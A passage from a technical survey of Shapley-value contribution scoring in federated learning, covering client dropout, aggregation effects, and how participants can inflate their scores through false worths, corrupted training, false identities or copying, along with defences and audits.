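With 30% of clients present per round, the completed values took roughly three times as long to compute. They also no longer add up to the actual improvement. The error fell by 8 points, but A and B get 9 in total because B gets credit for a round it missed. Fan and colleagues think only relative contributions matter, but anyone dividing a fixed sum has to rescale the values.

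### Random and informative absence

In all these tests, clients were absent only because the server had not picked them. *Combating Client Dropout in Federated Learning via Friend Model Substitution* (2022) distinguishes this from dropout, which the server does not control. If every client is equally likely to be absent, twins have equal expected values and absence only adds variance to the scores. But absence that depends on a client's equipment or data adds bias that more rounds don't remove.

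Suppose a hospital's update would add 3 in rounds when the hospital has rare cases and 1 in other rounds. The two kinds of round are equally common, so its average contribution is 2. If updates in rare-case rounds take longer to compute and miss the deadline half the time, the average over the rounds it attends converges to 1.67. If missed rounds count as zero, the average converges to 1.25.

The server's choice of clients can have a similar effect. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that groups clients by response time and tends to pick the faster groups more often. The method in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) picks clients partly by their contribution scores so far, so a low early estimate can reduce a client's chances of raising its score.

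*FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) studies how missing participants affect the trained model. Some devices respond too late, and some users refuse to share updates, perhaps because their data is sensitive or the model works badly for them. Training on the remaining devices produces a model suited to the users who respond, however many there are.

Their remedy is inverse probability weighting, which divides each observation by the probability of obtaining it. In the hospital example, the server obtains a rare-case contribution only half the time, so it counts each one twice. The average over all rounds is then 2, the correct value.

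The probabilities are hard to know. Goetze and colleagues assume that a user's data affects the decision to respond only through the user's satisfaction, which the app asks about. Since some users won't answer that question either, the method also needs a characteristic, such as processing power, that is related to satisfaction but doesn't itself affect whether the device responds. In a simulation, as the number of clients grew, the weighted model's accuracy came close to that of a model trained with no clients missing, while the unweighted model did not improve.

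### Weighting the scores

Goetze and colleagues correct the model but not the clients' scores. The same idea could be applied to scores by dividing each client's total by its probability of attending, but we find that this isn't enough to treat clients with identical data equally. Suppose A and B are two such clients, and each round brings an improvement of 1 if either or both attend. A attends 90% of rounds and B attends 45%, independently of each other. If both always attended, each would have a Shapley value of 1/2 per round.

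| Expected score per round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero when absent | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Divided by the client's own attendance | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Each marginal contribution weighted separately | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row still favours A because A more often attends without its twin and then gets all the credit. The third row corrects this by dividing each marginal contribution by the probability that all the participants involved are present. For example, B's contribution when it joins A can be measured only when both attend, which happens in 40.5% of rounds.

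This correction becomes very noisy for large coalitions. If ten clients each attend 90% of rounds independently, all ten are present in 35% of them. If each attends 30%, all ten are present about once in 170,000 rounds. If the server always picks exactly three clients, it never observes a larger coalition, and no weight can correct for that. Matrix completion estimates the missing worths using an assumption about how worths change over time.

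If clients are reliable and miss rounds only when the server doesn't select them, a simpler solution is for the server to call on all of them with a probability of, say, 10% in each round. It then computes values only in these full rounds and multiplies them by ten. Twins always attend full rounds together, so neither can gain from a lucky draw. With ten clients and three in an ordinary round, this increases communication by about 23%. The totals still depend on which rounds are full, and here too they don't add up exactly to the actual improvement.

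### Tests with staged failures

Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied failures in small groups of organisations. They trained image classifiers with 4 to 10 participants for 20 rounds and usually made the participant with the most data fail, so that it took part in only two rounds, at the start, middle or end of training. They measured contributions with Wang and colleagues' permutation sampler and found that these scores can indicate how much damage a valuable participant's failure would do.

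Timing also mattered, because the model partly forgets what it has learned. A participant that joined only for the last two rounds could improve the final model more than one that attended only early rounds. Adding up the improvement in each round can give early participants too much credit, because it includes progress that the model later loses. Wang and colleagues had expected late participants to matter less, since updates usually shrink as training goes on.

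Failures can also distort how worth is measured. In many systems, each participant tests the model on its own data, so when one fails, its test data is missing too. In the experiments with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the model appeared better than it was with that data missing. Stricker and colleagues avoided this problem in their contribution scores by using a fixed test set on the server.

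The failures in this study were planned and involved one participant at a time, so the study doesn't test how accurate the scores are when a participant's risk of failure depends on its data.

### The effect of the aggregation method

Even when every client takes part, the scores depend on how the server combines the updates. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight aggregation methods in more than 20,000 training runs on four image data sets, with three or five clients. They computed Shapley values in each round, gave earlier rounds more weight, and converted the totals into shares of a reward. In some cases with three clients, changing the method moved a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward.

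They also compared the shares with each client's fraction of the data. The table shows the average squared distance between the two, multiplied by 100, for CIFAR-10 with three clients. Lower is better. Krum, a method designed to resist attacks, discards updates that are far from the others.

| Sizes of the clients' data sets | Plain averaging | Krum | Equal shares for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 3.7 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
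| Somewhat unequal | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Nearly equal | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

When the data sets were nearly equal in size, paying everyone the same was closer to the benchmark than any of the eight methods. However, the benchmark is debatable, because additional data usually helps less and less, so a client with twice as much data need not have twice the Shapley value.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences. The study used five clients and GTG-Shapley, a truncated form of permutation sampling. When one client held 51% of the data, its average share was 0.19 with plain averaging and 0.21 and 0.22 with two methods designed for uneven data. The shares had a standard deviation of about 0.03 over ten repeats, so these differences could be due to chance. Geimer and colleagues compared individual runs instead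 of averages over repeats, which may partly explain why they found larger differences.

Random variation can also hide large differences in quality. In another test by Pejo and colleagues, one client had correct labels and another had completely random ones. With plain averaging, their shares were 0.20 and 0.19, again with standard deviations of about 0.03.

Different aggregation methods define different games, because a coalition's worth is the performance of the model that the server builds from its updates. The methods can therefore give clients different contributions, although Geimer and colleagues argue that methods with the same objective should give the same ones. Sampling more orders cannot remove these differences. Clients who plan to divide money by their contributions need to agree on the aggregation method before training starts.

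### Scores based on the direction of training

Two methods from 2026 look at the direction of the clients' updates. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, have the server train the current model briefly on a small validation set of its own. A coalition's worth then depends on the distance d between its average update and the server's update, whose length is L:

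worth = 1/(1 + d²/L²)

A coalition whose average update equals the server's has worth 1. The empty coalition changes nothing, so d = L and its worth is 1/2. The values in any round therefore add up to at most 1/2, whether the model is still improving quickly or has almost stopped, so the early rounds no longer dominate the total and the effects of the random draw average out better over a long run.

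Absent clients still get zero, however. In the experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 500 rounds. Each client attends 50 rounds on average, but we calculate that the difference in attendance between twins has a standard deviation of about 10 rounds. Kuznetsov and Wang sampled only 20 orders per round, but this is less of a problem than it seems because a client that attends 50 rounds has 1,000 sampled contributions in its total.

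The server also uses the running totals as weights when it averages the updates. When 20% or 50% of clients had wrong labels, this weighting produced the most accurate model of the four methods compared. But many honest clients with unusual data got a weight of zero, so such scores may be a poor basis for deciding what to pay clients.

In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of players by grouping clients whose updates point in similar directions, so that 100 clients form ten groups. They sample orders of the groups and divide each group's value among its members according to how well their updates match an update computed on the server's validation data. On a set of chest X-rays, the method took 14 seconds, while truncated sampling with 10,000 orders took more than five hours. The rank correlation between the method's values and the reference values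 was 0.965.

The correlation fell to 0.45 when all clients had similar data, because the groups were then arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues did not test the method with missing clients. Grouping might help when a client is missing, since the other members of its group could stand in for it, but only if their data is similar enough.

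## When participants misreport

The methods so far take every coalition's worth as given. But in many joint projects, a coalition's worth depends on what its members choose to submit, and members paid according to the result have a reason to cheat. Besides influencing who attends, they can falsify the worths or register under several names.

### The Shapley values of the reported game

Suppose B convinces the organizer of the glove game that a single right glove would sell for 0.3, when it is actually worth zero. The sampler then credits B with 0.3 whenever B arrives first, and the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the game with this false worth.

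The exact effect follows from writing B's Shapley value as a weighted sum of worths:

φ_B = 1/3 v(B) + 1/6 v(AB) + 1/6 v(BC) + 1/3 v(ABC) − 1/6 v(A) − 1/6 v(C) − 1/3 v(AC)

B's solo worth has a weight of 1/3 in B's Shapley value, so the lie raises that value by 0.1. It has a weight of −1/6 in the values of A and C, so they lose 0.05 each.

| Player | True game | Reported game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.617 |
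| B | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.117 |

Sampling more orders only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. After 50 orders, the estimate of B's Shapley value has a standard error of 0.05, so about half of the 95% intervals still include the true value of 0.167. After 10,000 orders, a typical interval runs from 0.260 to 0.274, and almost no intervals include the true value.

There is a limit to what a player can gain this way. For each coalition size, the coalitions that contain the player have a total weight of 1/n in that player's value. The worth of the grand coalition is usually hard to falsify because everyone sees the final result, which leaves n − 1 sizes. A player who can shift the worth of any smaller coalition containing it by at most η therefore gains at most

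η(n − 1)/n

In the glove game, B could gain up to 0.2 by adding 0.3 to the worths of B alone, A and B, and B and C. A player's solo worth is the best single worth to inflate, because it has as much weight as all the player's coalitions of any one other size combined.

A participant who lies about their solo worth gains only η/n, but the most they can gain by lying about all the smaller coalitions approaches η as n grows. In the data-valuation model of Tamine and colleagues, honest values shrink as the game grows, so a lie that shifts every coalition's worth by the same amount gains more relative to honest pay.

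If C tells the same lie as B, B and C each get 0.217 and A gets 0.567. If A tells it too, the lies cancel and everyone gets their true value. If only one of them then switches back to the truth, that participant loses 0.1.

### Training on the wrong data

A server that tests every model itself would catch a made-up score like B's. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works even against such a server. Each client holds several blocks of data, such as apartment listings from different regions. The server has already trained the final model on all the blocks, so the worth of the grand coalition is fixed. It then values the blocks by asking the clients to train more models on subsets of them.

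The clients keep their data, so the server can't easily check what they train on. A client that should use one of its blocks can secretly use all of them to raise the coalition's worth, or corrupt the block to lower it. The client gains by raising the worth if the coalition has a positive weight in the client's total, and by lowering it if the weight is negative. The weight is positive if the client owns a larger share of the blocks in the coalition than of all the blocks, and negative if it owns a smaller share.

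Suppose one person owns both right gloves, B and C, and the organizer values each glove separately. This person owns two-thirds of all the gloves but only one of the two gloves in each of the pairs AB and AC, so the worth of each pair has a weight of −1/6 in the owner's total. If the owner supplies a torn glove whenever the organizer tests one of these pairs, the worth of each pair falls from 1 to 0. The owner's total then rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and A's value falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

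Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks, choosing one client at random to cheat in each of 90 runs. The table shows how much the cheating client's value rose under five measures.

| Measure | Apartment rents | Bank customers | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
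| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Beta Shapley is a variant of the Shapley value that weights coalition sizes unequally. The leave-one-out percentages are large because the honest values were close to zero. In the rent data, all clients hold the same kind of records, so the attacker could raise some worths and lower others. In the other two tests, the clients hold different variables and secretly adding blocks rarely helps, so the attacker only corrupted data.

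### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues show when a measure that is a weighted sum of worths removes the incentive to cheat. A coalition with only part of a client's data must have zero weight, both in that client's value and in the others' combined value. A coalition with all the client's data, other than the grand coalition, must not have negative weight in the client's value or positive weight in the others' combined value. The client then wants every worth it can affect to be as high as possible. If it believes its real data produce the best model, honest training is its best strategy.

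Truth-Shapley meets this condition in two steps:

1. Treat each client, with all its data, as one player and compute ordinary Shapley values.
2. Divide each client's value among its blocks with a second Shapley calculation, in which a set of blocks is worth what the client's value would have been with only those blocks.

If one person owns both right gloves, step 1 gives A and that person 1/2 each, and step 2 gives each right glove 1/4. Tearing a glove during a test can change only how that person's 1/2 is divided between B and C.

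The measure still satisfies efficiency and additivity, but symmetry holds only between whole clients and between blocks of the same client. Identical blocks with different owners can therefore get different values. The null-player axiom becomes weaker in the same way.

Truth-Shapley was about as good as the Shapley value at choosing useful data. When the server kept the best four blocks of rent data, the model's accuracy was 91.2% with Truth-Shapley and 91.1% with honest Shapley values. The attack reduced accuracy with Shapley values to 88.5% but did not change accuracy with Truth-Shapley. Truth-Shapley also needs fewer evaluations. For three clients with four blocks each, we count 176 coalitions instead of 4,096, or eight if the server needs only the clients' totals.

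However, Truth-Shapley would not stop B's original lie. When each person owns one glove, it equals the ordinary Shapley value, so B still gains 0.1 by claiming a solo worth of 0.3. The proof excludes this lie by assuming that clients can't submit anything better than their real data. A client that borrows better data for the tests breaks the same assumption. Zheng and colleagues also leave open the case of a client that wants to damage the final model.

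### Scoring on hidden data

Some participants submit false data from the start, for example by duplicating records. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) discourage this in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* by scoring the data on a validation set that the participants haven't seen. A coalition's worth is how much learning from its data increases the log probability that a Bayesian model gives to this set.

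Logarithmic scores reward honest reporting of beliefs. Someone who thinks a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70% and −0.76 from reporting 90%. Similarly, submitting every record three times makes the model too confident and lowers its expected score.

Sim and colleagues prove that a participant maximizes its expected Shapley value by submitting its true data, provided that the others do so and everyone agrees on the statistical model. Unbiased sampling preserves this result because it leaves the expected value unchanged. In tests with three participants, a participant received a higher value for submitting its true data than for withholding half of it, corrupting labels or inputs, tripling the data set or adding invented records. When the validation set was very noisy, participants received a higher value for some kinds of misreporting than for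 honest reporting.

If the organizer rescales the values afterwards to fit a fixed budget, using a factor that depends on the submissions, the proof no longer applies. The organizer therefore has to set the payment per unit of score in advance. The proof also assumes that nobody submits data under more than one name.

### False identities

Suppose two people own the same file and a buyer will pay 1 for a copy from either of them. Either owner alone can bring in the full 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one registers twice, there are three identical players with 1/3 each, and the cheat collects 2/3.

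Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, find the same gain in the opposite case, where a model needs every provider's data. If one of two providers splits its data into two parts that are useless without each other, its share also rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In both cases, if there are n players and one of them uses k names, that player multiplies its share by nk/(n + k − 1).

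Each extra name adds less than the one before. Against a single rival, the second name adds 1/6 and the third adds 1/12. With a fee of 0.1 per extra name, a participant would still gain by registering a second name but not a third.

Changing the formula can't solve the problem if the organizer has to pay out everything. The reported game is identical to one with three honest owners of the file, so any rule that treats identical players equally must give each name 1/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values in every reported game and make false names unprofitable.

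Using false names can also lower a participant's total Shapley value. Suppose one voter has two votes and two others have one each. If a proposal needs three votes, the first voter has a Shapley value of 2/3, but splitting into two single-vote players reduces the total to 1/2. If it needs all four votes, splitting raises the first voter's total from 1/3 to 1/2. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) points out that the characteristic function is not enough to analyse false names. It gives the worth of each coalition of registered players, but not the ways a player could divide its votes.

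A participant can also gain by hiding resources. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives an example with the same worths as the glove game. Someone who owns both right gloves gets 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total, but would get 1/2 by hiding one of them. The paper suggests an anonymity-proof Shapley value that participants cannot exploit this way. Truth-Shapley also removes the gain here, because the owner gets 1/2 either way. But it takes the list of clients as given, so the file owner can still gain by registering twice.

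### Rules that resist copying

Copying is a particular problem with data. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Markets* that people can copy data at almost no cost, unlike land, labour or capital. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) proposed an early payment rule that resists copying.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study players who add copies of themselves to games where contributions shrink as coalitions grow, in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. A copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original or another copy, so only the first of them to arrive in a random order earns anything. With more copies, the first one tends to arrive earlier, when contributions are larger. They prove that extra copies never lower the player's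 total Shapley value. As the number of copies grows, this total approaches what the player is worth alone.

The Banzhaf value, by contrast, gives every coalition equal weight. With k extra copies, the player's total is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original value, so the first copy leaves the total unchanged and each later one reduces it. The table shows both totals in a three-player game where the player adds 3 on its own, 2 on average when joining one other player and 1 when joining both.

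| Extra copies | Total Shapley value | Total Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues also give a general test. A rule withstands copying in these games if and only if copying never increases the total weight on coalitions up to any given size. Their Robust Shapley value passes this test by giving less weight to small coalitions.

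But these rules can hurt honest players. In the file example, registering twice lowers the cheat's Robust Shapley value from 1/2 to 1/3 and the honest rival's from 1/2 to 1/6. With the Banzhaf value, the cheat keeps 1/2 and the rival drops to 1/4. The Robust Shapley value leaves half of the proceeds undistributed, and the Banzhaf value leaves a quarter. If the organizer scales the payments up to distribute everything, the cheat gets 2/3 again under either rule.

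Even with the ordinary Shapley value, copying does not always increase the copier's total. Suppose the gloves were files and the organizer could sell only one pair. If B made a copy, B's total would stay at 1/6, while C's would fall to 1/12 and A's would rise to 3/4, because A's left glove could be paired with more right gloves. The theorem doesn't apply here because B's contributions don't always shrink as coalitions grow.

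Burnat and Davidson try to remove copies before the calculation. They group similar records, keep a representative of each group, compute values for the groups and divide each group's value among its owners. In a simulation with eight providers, one provider used three names and duplicated some of its data. This multiplied its Shapley payment by 1.74, but grouping reduced the factor to 0.96.

Grouping did not help when the provider split its data among three names without any overlap. The provider received 1.61 times the honest payment with grouping and 1.60 times without it. The organizer can't link such accounts by looking for similar records, so it needs other evidence, such as identity checks or linked payment details. With a loose similarity threshold, grouping merged honest providers' data, which raised the factor to 1.84. The right threshold also depends on the data, since the method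 worked at 0.90 and above on a collection of images but at 0.90 and below on news texts.

### Lies and random noise

A measure can be very stable under noise and still be easy to manipulate. Random errors in the worths tend to average out, but a participant who lies pushes a player's value in the direction they want every time.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value for noisy data valuation. In the glove game, the Banzhaf values are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. They add up to 1.25, more than the total worth of 1, so the Banzhaf value is better suited to ranking players than to dividing money.

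A measure's safety margin is the smallest change in the worths that could reverse its ranking of two players. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the worths. This comparison covers only games where the two players' average contributions differ by at least some gap at every coalition size. With 20 players, the margin equals the gap for leave-one-out, and is 13 times the gap for the Shapley value and 512 times for the Banzhaf value. No measure in the same family has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

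The reason is that the Shapley value puts a lot of weight on a few evaluations. With 20 players, a player's solo worth has a weight of 1/20, so its error hardly averages out. If every worth has an independent error with standard deviation τ, we calculate that the error of an exact Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 0.1τ, compared with about 0.002τ for the Banzhaf value. Both figures assume that one evaluates all coalitions. In practice, using a small sample adds further error.

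Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random start of training. They compared the rankings of 20 images, five of them mislabelled. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.86 for the Banzhaf value and 0.04 for the Shapley value. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily more useful. In tests on 13 data sets, the Banzhaf value found mislabelled examples better than the Shapley value on eight, equally well on one and less well on four.

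*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) examines how much the rankings change when a model's performance is measured differently. Banzhaf rankings again tended to be more stable, but the advantage depends on the data. On a data set of Titanic passengers, the performance measures agreed most closely on contributions to medium-sized coalitions. The Banzhaf value depends mostly on these contributions because most coalitions are medium-sized. With 100 players, about 96% of coalitions have between 40 and 60 members. The Banzhaf value therefore reflects little of the usefulness of data that help mainly in small collections.

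None of this protects against lies. B's false solo worth of 0.3 raises its Banzhaf value by 0.075 and its Shapley value by 0.1. But if B can raise the worth of all the smaller coalitions that contain it by η, its Banzhaf value rises by 3η/4 and its Shapley value by only 2η/3. In the rent data of Zheng and colleagues, the attack also raised the Banzhaf value by a larger percentage than the Shapley value.

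### Checks a coordinator can run

As a first check, the coordinator can evaluate some coalitions several times. The spread of the results shows how much noise to expect, which the coordinator needs to know before accusing anyone. Repetition doesn't expose a participant who gives the same false report every time.

The coordinator can catch less careful liars by comparing orders. The worth of A and B together shouldn't depend on who arrived first, so the coordinator can take a new measurement in each order and look for a difference larger than the noise. The coordinator can also check whether the worths along a walk are plausible. With B's false solo worth, the order B, C, A has worths of 0.3, 0 and 1, which implies that C's arrival destroyed value. A more careful B would avoid this by also claiming 0.3 for B and C together. This raises B's value further, to 0.317, and returns C's to 1/6, so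 only A has a reason to complain.

For lies that pass these tests, the coordinator has to audit some worths independently, for example by supervising the training. Choosing coalitions uniformly at random would be inefficient, because with 20 players a given player's solo coalition is one of about a million. A better method uses random orders:

1. Draw a random order and take the coalition made up of the player and everyone who came before it.
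2. Measure this coalition's worth under supervision and subtract it from the reported worth.
3. Repeat this and average the differences.

Each audit draws a coalition that includes the player, with probability equal to that coalition's weight in the player's value. The average difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much the false worths of these coalitions raised that value. In the glove game, a third of audits draw B's solo coalition and find a difference of 0.3, so the average approaches 0.1. If differences can only lie between 0 and 0.3, 67 audits are enough by Hoeffding's inequality to estimate B's gain to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If several members of a coalition could have lied, the audit doesn't show which of them did.

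Fewer audits may be enough to deter cheating. Suppose B loses its whole payment if the coordinator finds the lie. With one audit, B escapes detection two-thirds of the time, and its expected payment is 0.178, slightly more than the 0.167 it would get by reporting honestly. With two audits, its expected payment falls to 0.119. The coordinator should allow for noise before imposing such a penalty, because an honest participant's results also vary slightly between evaluations.

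The server can also hide from clients which other clients are in a coalition. This makes Zheng and colleagues' attack harder, because a client cannot tell whether a coalition's weight is positive or negative. We find that the weights of all coalitions with the same part of a client's data add up to zero, so a change that shifts all their worths equally gains nothing. But the owner of both right gloves would still gain by tearing one, since a torn glove only matters when A is present to complete the pair.

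If two accounts may belong to the same person, the coordinator can merge them into one player and recompute the values. In the file example, their joint share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so a sixth of the proceeds depends on whether one person owns both accounts. The coordinator can then decide whether it is worth asking for proof of identity.
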